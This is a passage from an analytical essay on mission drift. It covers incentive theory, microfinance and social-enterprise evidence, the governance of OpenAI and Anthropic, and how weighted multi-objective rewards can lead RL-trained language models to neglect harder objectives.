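0.6*t*₁ + 0.4*t*₂ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)²/2.

Both tasks tire her equally and the financial task pays more, so she works only on the financial task. She stops when the marginal cost of effort, which here equals her total effort, reaches 0.6. She therefore chooses *t*₁ = 0.6 and *t*₂ = 0, for a net gain of 0.18. Splitting the same effort equally between the tasks would reduce her net gain to 0.12.

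If work on one task doesn't make the other more tiring, the total burden of her effort is *t*₁²/2 + *t*₂²/2. At the same rates of pay, she now puts an effort of 0.6 into the financial task and 0.4 into the social one.

The amount of neglect therefore depends on how much the tasks compete for the same time and energy. When they compete completely, even rates of 0.51 for commercial work and 0.49 for social work would end all social work. The same danger arises when developers train an AI model on a weighted sum of rewards. Equal rates would leave the worker indifferent, so she would be willing to divide her effort however her manager asked.

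An employer that could measure the social task could simply pay more for it. When it can't, it has to pay less for the financial task instead. If the employer measures the financial task without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay reduces to

*α* = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

*B*₁ is what a little more financial effort is worth to the employer, *B*₂ is the same for social effort, and *k* is how much social effort each extra unit of financial effort displaces. Suppose a visit to collect a debt is worth $10 to a lender but displaces half a visit to a client who needs advice. If a full advice visit is worth $12, the lender should pay $4 for each collection visit. If an advice visit is worth $20, the lender should pay nothing extra for collection visits, even though it can count them perfectly. If the two tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the bonus should be larger.

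Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work for a fixed wage, even without a bonus. Suppose our worker willingly supplies one unit of effort, and the benefit to the organization is the product of her effort on the two tasks, *t*₁ × *t*₂, so each task is useless without the other. On a fixed wage, her manager can ask her to divide her effort equally, for a benefit of 0.25. Any bonus for the financial task alone would make her work harder, but she would put all her effort into that task and the benefit would fall to zero.

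Besides setting pay, employers can influence effort through job design and rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, then give stronger incentives only to the person with the measurable job. The French enterprises that separated production supervisors from counsellors divided the work in roughly this way. But a supervisor with a large output bonus would probably be less willing to release a trainee for a housing appointment, so this solution fits poorly with regular negotiation between the two groups. Rules, such as a ban on cancelling counselling sessions, can also protect a task that is hard to reward.

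The example's extreme results assume that the worker doesn't care which task she does. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, a theoretical paper, considers managers who do care and argues that a company whose profit is easier to measure than its social impact may do best to appoint someone biased toward impact. Its owners can then reward profit strongly without distorting how the manager divides resources. If so, a large profit bonus is not by itself a sign of mission drift. But this works only if the owners can recognize a sincere candidate.

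### Loan officers and poor clients

A loan officer's pay usually depends on something easy to count, and lenders have long known that this could work against poor clients. Aubert, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2002) describe lenders that paid bonuses to officers who reached thresholds for repayment and number of borrowers. *Designing credit agent incentives to prevent mission drift in pro-poor microfinance institutions* (2009), by the same economists, analyses what a lender should do instead.

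Their argument starts from the fact that the loan officer knows the clients and the lender does not. A for-profit lender can safely reward officers for repayment, since it wants clients who repay. But if richer clients repay more reliably, the same reward will lead officers at a lender that exists to serve the poor to prefer richer clients. No bonus based only on repayment will get that lender the proportion of poor clients it wants.

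Suppose a loan officer earns $10 for every loan repaid. A poor street trader has a 90% chance of repaying and a shopkeeper has a 98% chance, so the officer can expect $9.00 from the trader and $9.80 from the shopkeeper. The lender could add $1 for each poor client, which would raise the expected payment for the trader to $10.00. But the officer could then report the shopkeeper as poor and expect $10.80. To remove this temptation, the lender has to check some clients' wealth and punish false reports. If a false report costs the officer $8 when discovered, the lender must check at least one client in eight.

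At some lenders in the 2002 paper, branch managers picked borrowers at random, assessed their wealth and compared it with what the loan officers had reported. The lenders also tried to hire officers who cared about the poor, though the prospect of bribes from richer applicants could attract people who didn't.

Checking every client's income would be expensive. A working paper by Aubert and colleagues suggests using cheaper indicators of poverty. Digital Divide Data's partner used such indicators when it asked about goats and televisions. Average loan size is even cheaper to measure, but it reveals little about who the clients are. The 2009 article concludes that a lender may have to give up selecting clients by wealth if checks cost too much.

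*When Pro-Poor Microcredit Institutions Favor Richer Borrowers* models how the problem can also arise between a lender and its funder. Both want the same share of loans to go to the poor, but the funder can't see how hard the lender works to find good projects. The incentives the funder offers for that effort can shift loans toward richer borrowers. This is a version of the resource dependence account in which the funder doesn't want the lender to drift.

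### A bonus experiment in Pakistan

In *Mission and the Bottom Line*, Giné, Mansuri and Shrestha (2018) tested how bonuses affect staff with two goals at the National Rural Support Program, a large Pakistani non-profit. Its field assistants formed villagers into community organizations of about 15 members, who met to save, learn skills and plan local projects. They also lent money to members and collected the repayments. The non-profit had recently moved most of the assistants from its main branches to offices near the villages, where their supervisors could no longer watch them. It wanted to know whether bonuses could help.

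The researchers randomly divided 35 branches, with 162 field assistants, into three groups. One group could earn a credit bonus for lending and repayment. Another could earn a social bonus for new community organizations, regular meetings and members' savings. The third stayed on a fixed salary. The bonuses ran for 15 months and added at most 20% to a base salary of about $50 a month, according to *Profits and Mission* (2017), an earlier version of the paper.

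| | Lending and repayment | Community organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bonus | Better, but only on the rewarded measures | Lower quality |
| Social bonus, assistants working alone | Better, by as much as under the credit bonus | Better |
| Social bonus, assistants working in teams | Worse | Worse |

Among assistants who worked alone, the credit bonus damaged the social goal, but the social bonus did not damage the credit goal. If the two tasks had only competed for the assistants' time, each bonus should have damaged the other goal. Giné and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that good social work also produces repayment. Over 90% of the assistants said that regular, punctual meetings made members more creditworthy. Pressing people for money discouraged members in arrears from coming to meetings. In the 2018 version, Giné and colleagues argued that only such spillovers could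 explain the pattern, but in the published version (2022) they say that the results also fit a model in which staff care about the people they help.

The harm in teams is harder to interpret. Assistants offered the social bonus became less motivated by the work itself, and those in teams were more inclined to leave the effort to their partners. But the experiment did not assign people to teams at random, and 35 branches is a small sample for comparing subgroups.

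The 2017 version concluded that a fixed wage is best for an organization that cares about both goals, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. That advice is sensible for an employer whose staff work in teams, but the experiment's own results favour the social bonus for assistants working alone.

The experiment did not show whether the credit bonus led assistants to choose richer borrowers. Giné and colleagues cite other research, including a 2005 study by McKim and Hughart, that found credit incentives can shift lending toward richer clients. They also cite Siwale and Ritchie's case study of two Zambian lenders, where most credit officers found it hard to combine collecting loans with empowering clients and eventually put collection first.

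Jung and Shin (2022), in *Social Performance Incentives in Mission-Driven Firms*, found more encouraging evidence on rewarding social results in a study of 186 Korean companies with social missions. Social performance improved after companies introduced bonuses for it, and their finances did not worsen. The improvement was larger where managers thought social performance was measurable. The companies chose whether to introduce the bonuses, so those that did may already have been paying more attention to their missions.

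Bonuses for financial work can help a hybrid whose staff neglect revenue. Vladasel and colleagues note that social enterprises rarely use financial incentives, partly because founders fear mission drift. In an online experiment reported in *Revenue Drift, Incentives, and Effort Allocation in Social Enterprises* (2022), bonuses shifted workers' effort to commercial tasks. Large bonuses also attracted people who cared less about helping others, while small ones didn't change who applied. A small bonus might therefore have helped an enterprise like Aspire notice its losses sooner, but it would not have fixed the catalogue's poor sales.

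### Social accounts in two Italian enterprises

Tommaso Ramus and Antonino Vaccaro followed two Italian work integration enterprises that tried to recover from mission drift by measuring their social results. IESE Insight's *How to stay true to social goals under economic pressures* calls them Alpha and Beta. Both handled waste, and their workers included immigrants, former prisoners and people with addictions. Financial pressure in the early 2000s had led both to abandon or distort their original purpose.

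Both enterprises adopted social accounting, measuring social goals and reporting the results to staff and partners, but Beta did little else. Its social measures were harder to draw up and defend than its commercial ones. People came to see the reports as marketing, and Beta's own staff stopped believing them. Its president eventually said that Beta could probably become an ordinary company "without changing anything".

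Alpha first looked for outside organizations that shared its social aims, such as non-profits, public bodies and volunteer groups. It agreed on projects with them, carried out the projects, and only then measured and reported the results. Over the five-year study, Alpha recovered its social commitment.

Partners who have worked on a project can tell whether a report about it is honest, and they will be disappointed if no other project follows. This made it harder to treat Alpha's reports as marketing. Unlike the reports, the joint projects also gave Alpha's staff work on the social mission again.

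This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a comparison of two enterprises. Alpha's leaders may have been more committed to the mission, which would explain both why they looked for partners and why Alpha recovered, even if the partnerships made little difference. Beta's experience is firmer evidence, because it shows that an enterprise can publish social accounts for years without recovering from mission drift.

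### How measurement affects staff

Beer and colleagues carried out 53 interviews and spent 26 days observing work at Organic Earth and Youth Futures. They found that measurement could strengthen or weaken employees' sense that their work was worthwhile, depending on whether it helped them do the job, whether it showed the difference they had made, and whether they had any say in it.

Youth Futures had 250 staff and supported about 4,500 young people a year, mostly with government money. Its funders counted how many residents found work and kept it. Some residents had addictions or severe mental illness and could not yet get up in the morning. The fundraising manager said the real achievement was "the tiny little steps" they took, which the support department's own performance figures left out. Another manager described helping someone into a job and getting no credit from the funders for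 any of that work after the person gave the job up.

A different tool at Youth Futures, the Outcome Star, became part of the help residents received. Residents and their support workers used it to score the residents' progress in areas such as budgeting and self-care. A resident who thought he deserved a seven for budgeting would ask why he had a two, which could start a conversation about his spending.

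Beer and colleagues studied how staff felt about their work, not whether it succeeded. One manager said that stressed colleagues cheered up when they heard they had dealt with 200 young people. That number measured how busy they had been, but not how many of the 200 were better off.

### Do social measures distort too?

If paying loan officers for repayment makes them neglect the poor, paying them for a social measure may make them neglect whatever that measure leaves out. The Pakistani social bonus rewarded meetings and savings because nobody could directly observe whether villagers were becoming more confident or better organized. An assistant could therefore have earned it by holding meetings that did not help villagers in either way.

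Research reviewed by Beer and colleagues shows that organizations with social missions often measure their activities and finances because the ultimate benefits of their work are hard to measure. Managers then pay attention to efficiency and revenue. Outside pressure can also encourage organizations to report selectively and game the measures. On this evidence, badly chosen social measures can contribute to the mission drift they were meant to prevent.

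Common standards could make manipulation harder, because organizations would no longer choose their own measures. But standards also have drawbacks, as Youth Futures found when a funder introduced a framework with sector-wide benchmarks. A housing manager recalled that the organization's policies had once fitted on two sheets of paper, and held her hands a metre apart to show the size of the current folder. Funders also kept changing their requirements, and several times a year they asked the organization to revise up to six months of past figures. This left staff less time for residents and made it harder to compare one year with the next. Companies can also use a standard mainly for publicity. Beer and colleagues cite research on firms that promote their scores under B Corp certification, a private standard for social and environmental performance, to show their commitment to good causes.

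These problems are serious, but an organization that measures only money still gives its staff a reason to neglect the mission. A social measure probably causes less distortion the closer it is to the benefit itself. Restored sight, for example, is much easier to verify than a young person's independence. Aravind, an Indian social enterprise that works to prevent avoidable blindness, measures its cataract operations closely and has used the results to treat more poor patients.

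The effect of a measure also depends on how managers use it. People have more reason to manipulate a measure that determines pay or funding than one they use to investigate a problem. Support and housing workers at Youth Futures reviewed both departments' figures for each resident every two weeks, in meetings much like the spaces of negotiation in France. When a manager and her team saw from the housing figures that evictions were rising, they traced the increase to the temporary staff who covered night shifts, often different people each night. She stopped using them, and evictions fell sharply. Meanwhile, the organization's unpaid rent passed £700,000. Senior managers had reviewed that figure every month but had not acted on it.

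## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies with a public mission and commercial investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have the same measurement problem as Youth Futures, on a much larger scale. They can report their revenue every quarter but can't count the disasters their caution prevented. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has a similar aim.

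OpenAI and Anthropic resemble a microfinance lender more than a bakery in that the product they sell is itself supposed to do good. It could also harm people who never bought it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the company's governance, argues that customers and suppliers can bargain for terms that suit them, while the general public has no contract with an AI company and so cannot charge it for the risks it imposes.

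### OpenAI's first two forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. In its founding announcement, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 Charter was unusually explicit for a hybrid in putting the mission first. OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

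Training large models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft became the main investor.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned under a mostly new board. The old board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run an AI company without engineers and computers. This fits the resource dependence account, in which the resources include skilled staff as well as money. It doesn't prove that commercial interests overrode the mission, since the board never said it had acted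 to stop a dangerous product, and many employees may have thought the board was wrong about Altman.

The episode led to OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to.

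### Who gained from the 2025 conversion

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft received about 27%, a stake Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The remainder went to other investors and employees.

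The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns. Suppose that the caps of all the investors had added up to *C*, and that the company eventually has a total of *V* to distribute to its owners. If investors are paid first, the non-profit would have received *V* − *C* under the old arrangement, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. Under the new one it receives 0.26*V*. The old arrangement is better for the non-profit only if

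*V* > *C* / 0.74.

The table uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for *C*, which puts the dividing line at about $1.35 trillion.

| Total to distribute | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The non-profit therefore gave up most of an enormous windfall in exchange for a large stake now. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented this as a gain in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the Foundation had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. This argument is reasonable if AGI turns out to be only moderately profitable. But the cap was meant for the case in which AGI earned its owners more than any company ever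 had, and in that case the public would now receive much less than it would have under the cap.

### What the attorneys general required

The Delaware attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of non-profits incorporated in the state, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Neither she nor California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to the conversion, but both set conditions. The main conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

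| Condition | Its limits |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | It lasts only while the Foundation keeps its special control shares, and the Foundation's board may give these up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | On other matters they can weigh shareholders' interests |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | The committee has to be willing to use this power |
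| Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board | The others may sit on both boards |
| California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker control rights | He gains time to investigate and go to court, but no veto |

The strictest rule forbids OpenAI's directors to trade safety for revenue, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may do to some extent as long as they weigh the two. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organize letters urging the attorneys general to block the conversion, called this rule one of two "silver linings".

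Much then depends on what counts as a safety issue. The decision to release a model that could help someone make a weapon clearly counts. The decision to have ChatGPT flatter its users so that they return more often could be seen as a safety issue or a product decision, and the company's managers will usually be the first to classify it.

The overlap between the boards is the main weakness. Directors who sit on both have to oversee business decisions they approved themselves. California requires these directors to have annual training on their duty to the mission, but the company's own compliance officer will provide it, along with outside lawyers. A court in San Francisco can be asked to uphold the non-profit's powers, so a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) went too far in calling its control "illusory". But after the events of 2023, it is fair to doubt how readily a board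 would use those powers against the chief executive.

Unlike French work integration enterprises, OpenAI does not have to stay accredited, but Bonta's office will meet its senior managers every quarter. The office may also hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine the changes that require notice. This is more supervision than most companies with a public mission receive, but officials will still depend heavily on OpenAI to tell them what its models can do.

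### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying the charity he had helped fund. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status.

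The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

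The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The time limit, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years, makes gradual drift hard to challenge, because objections to the first small change seem exaggerated and the limit may pass before the pattern is obvious. Public officials who receive regular reports are better placed than donors to act in time.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

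Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not set how much weight each must receive, so a board could meet this requirement by giving up a tenth of the company's profits for safety, or only a thousandth.

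Delaware's statute lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue under it, even if the company's conduct harms them. The statute also protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least once every two years. California requires OpenAI to publish a report every year.

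Anthropic acknowledges that being a public benefit corporation is not enough. This legal form allows directors to serve the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Evidence from microfinance supports this caution, since neither the development-minded owners of Compartamos nor the borrowers' trusts at SKS proved a strong safeguard.

### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove some directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and since then trustees have chosen their successors, who serve renewable one-year terms.

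The trust gained its rights in stages, and since February 2026 it has been entitled to elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the seats on 7 October. One of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for more than four months the directors it had chosen could not have outvoted him.

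Anthropic changed the balance again when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the sale, describes a single new share held by a company the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

| | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
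|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation's board chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can decide the other three |
| Financial stake of the body that protects the mission | About 26% at the conversion | None |
| Largest outside investors | Microsoft, about 27% at the conversion | Amazon, 14.6%, and Google, 13.4% |

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without general voting rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that one of the trust's four choices needs further approval.

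The two designs have opposite weaknesses. The OpenAI Foundation can fund charitable work on a vast scale, but its wealth rises and falls with the company it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, but they have little to bargain with besides their votes. Because Anthropic is not a non-profit, no attorney general represents the public as its beneficiary if the trustees abuse or neglect their powers.

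### How the trust can be changed

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. "Failsafe" provisions also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

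The size of that majority matters because a trust that investors can easily abolish has only advisory power. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so outsiders could not read the terms of the safeguard they were being asked to rely on.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing for the share sale to mean that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees receive a class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited matters.

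This protects Anthropic well against an investor who wants it to release a model early, but it protects the mission less well against the founders. The filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). They may be, but the trust was supposed to provide judgment independent of theirs. Employees are also an uncertain check, because they might defend the mission against the founders or side with the chief executive, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

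Who serves as a trustee or director also matters. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and it has since added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Its three directors in October were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they may have to rely on his staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

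### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic discloses on the first page of its filing that it must balance investors' returns against its public purpose, that a trust elects most of the board, and that the founders control the general vote. This disclosure helps protect the mission because it makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were misled about who is in charge or that they were promised maximum profit.

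Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of the risk to human survival and thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He summarizes the filing as presenting a core business plan of having AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it cannot do this.

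Securities law partly explains this, because a prospectus is meant to tell buyers how they might lose money. But a company still checks its prospectus more carefully than anything else it says about itself. If managers describe the mission more strongly to the public than to share buyers, the two descriptions will eventually conflict, probably when a safety measure becomes expensive.

### Has either company drifted?

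OpenAI has moved far from its founding promise to work without needing a financial return, and it now has shareholders who expect a return with no cap. As at Compartamos, the clearest change is in how the gains are divided. The change began because OpenAI needed more money than donors could provide, as the resource dependence account predicts. The comparison with 2015 is more favourable on safety, where directors may consider only the mission. This rule, which OpenAI adopted because two attorneys general asked for it, is more precise than anything in the 2015 announcement, and public officials can hold the company to it.

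Anthropic is harder to judge because it promised a balance from the beginning. Its first charter named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" as its public benefit, and later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit", as Willison (2026) found in the company's filings. Neither phrase gives outsiders much to measure the company against. Anthropic also argues that safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which requires commercial success. The founders of Compartamos defended their profits in a similar way. Anthropic's argument may well be correct, but a company can use it to count almost any growth as service to its mission.

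Spending commitments are the strongest reason to expect pressure on both companies. Zinner puts Anthropic's at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At that rate it would earn about $67 billion a year, and the next year's payments would take all of it. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, which removes the immediate danger. But the full commitments equal more than 13 years of current revenue, and Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly. OpenAI is in a similar position, with computing deals made in 2025 that Smol AI, a newsletter, put at $1.4 trillion.

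Suppliers have influence over Anthropic even though they have no votes. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers to finance its payments and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Contracts set when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner cautions that none of this proves that a supplier has put pressure on the company.

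Some employees have concluded that commercial pressure already outweighs the mission. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

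Two resignations from companies with thousands of employees are weak evidence about how either company makes decisions, though Robinson had seen more of OpenAI's safety work than most people. Departures can also cause drift, because an AI company that loses its most worried employees has fewer people to object to the next release.

The best evidence against drift at Anthropic is its decision to delay training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced that the company would postpone the main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also changed its safety policy to stop the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve and, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each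 new frontier model for capabilities research.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes a little further than that, and the founders' votes kept new shareholders from easily preventing it. Anthropic seems to lose little by the delay, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

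## Training AI models on several rewards at once

An AI company also has to balance its goals when it trains a model. Developers want a chatbot to answer helpfully and to refuse dangerous requests, and they can score the two separately. Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic published in 2022, mainly balances these two goals. But developers usually combine the scores for such goals into a single number before training, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues note in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).

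Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model produces several outputs for a prompt, such as a maths problem. A program or a second model gives each output a reward, which is a number rating how good it was. The training process then adjusts the model slightly to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many repetitions, small differences in reward can add up to large differences in behaviour.

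When there are several rewards, developers usually combine them by scalarization, most often as a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents, models that look things up before they answer, on two rewards. One measures the accuracy of the answer and the other measures progress in finding the right material. Both run from 0 to 1, and the second has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. A better search can still outweigh a smaller difference in accuracy. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 for accuracy after a perfect search totals 0.75, which beats an answer that scores 0.7 after a useless search.

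### When a weighted sum abandons an objective

Suppose training puts a share *a* of a model's capacity into one objective, with a weight of 0.6, and the rest into another, with a weight of 0.4. If both have diminishing returns, the total might be

0.6√*a* + 0.4√(1 − *a*).

This is largest when (1 − *a*)/*a* = (0.4/0.6)², which gives *a* = 9/13, or about 0.69. Both objectives get a substantial share. If returns increase instead, the total might be

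0.6*a*² + 0.4(1 − *a*)².

| Share for the first objective (*a*) | Total with diminishing returns | Total with increasing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With increasing returns, the best share is 1, and the second objective gets nothing despite having 40% of the weight. An even split totals 0.25 whatever the weights are, while giving everything to the objective with the higher weight always totals at least 0.5. The worker in the multitask model similarly dropped the lower-paid task when both tasks drew on the same energy. Returns may increase when half-finished work is worth little, as with a program that fails every test until all its parts work.

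Training moves in small steps, so it may not find the better extreme. At *a* = 0.3, a little more capacity adds more to the total if it goes to the second objective. A model that starts there will move toward *a* = 0 and lose the objective with the larger weight.

The Pareto front is the set of best available compromises, where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A weighted sum of the objectives cannot select compromises where the front bends inward, as it does with increasing returns. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) demonstrated this in a standard test problem, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The weighted sum missed the solutions in the bend even with 11 sets of weights. Chebyshev scalarization, which judges an outcome by the objective that falls furthest short of its ideal, found several of them but not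 the whole front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the other non-linear formulas it tried failed in practice, although such formulas look good in theory.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that the problem is especially serious for language models because small changes to a model affect its results in irregular ways. They may overstate the problem for goals that matter only on average. Keeping one model for each objective and picking one at random for each prompt would average 0.5 on both objectives in the example, twice what the even split achieves. A single model whose outputs vary at random could in principle do the same. Neither approach would help a user who needs one answer to be both correct and safe.

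### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

One reward can dominate training even when all the weights are equal, and the simplest reason is that its values span a wider range. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose one output has the right format and scores 1 for correctness, while another has the wrong format and scores 2.5. The second has the higher total, 2.5 to 2. Although both rewards have a weight of 1, the format reward cannot make up for a difference of more than one point in correctness.

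A reward also has more influence if it distinguishes between outputs more often. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight prompts and four outputs for each. A detailed reward ranks the four outputs for every prompt, while a pass-or-fail reward gives all four a zero for seven of the prompts and picks out one success for the eighth. The detailed reward therefore shapes nearly every adjustment to the model. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for training on several objectives, likewise showed that joint training could fail to reach the best results on an objective that rarely gave feedback.

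Finally, some rewards are easier to earn than others. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small open model, to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped over those steps. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

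This is the closest parallel in AI training to mission drift. The developers valued correctness at least as much as brevity, but the model improved first at brevity, which was easier. The damage was partly temporary, however, and the developers could see it on a chart within hours or days, whereas a hybrid organization may need years to notice that it has neglected its harder goal.

### Scoring outputs against each other

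Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with others for the same prompt. It turns an output's total reward into a normalized score, called an advantage:

advantage = (output's total − group average) / group's standard deviation.

The training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It doesn't require a second model to predict how well an output should do.

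With several rewards, this calculation discards information. Suppose a model produces two outputs, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the outputs total 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they total 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces an output that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns only one.

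Without the division, the two cases would have different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues left it out in the tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the model's outputs had the correct format in the final test.

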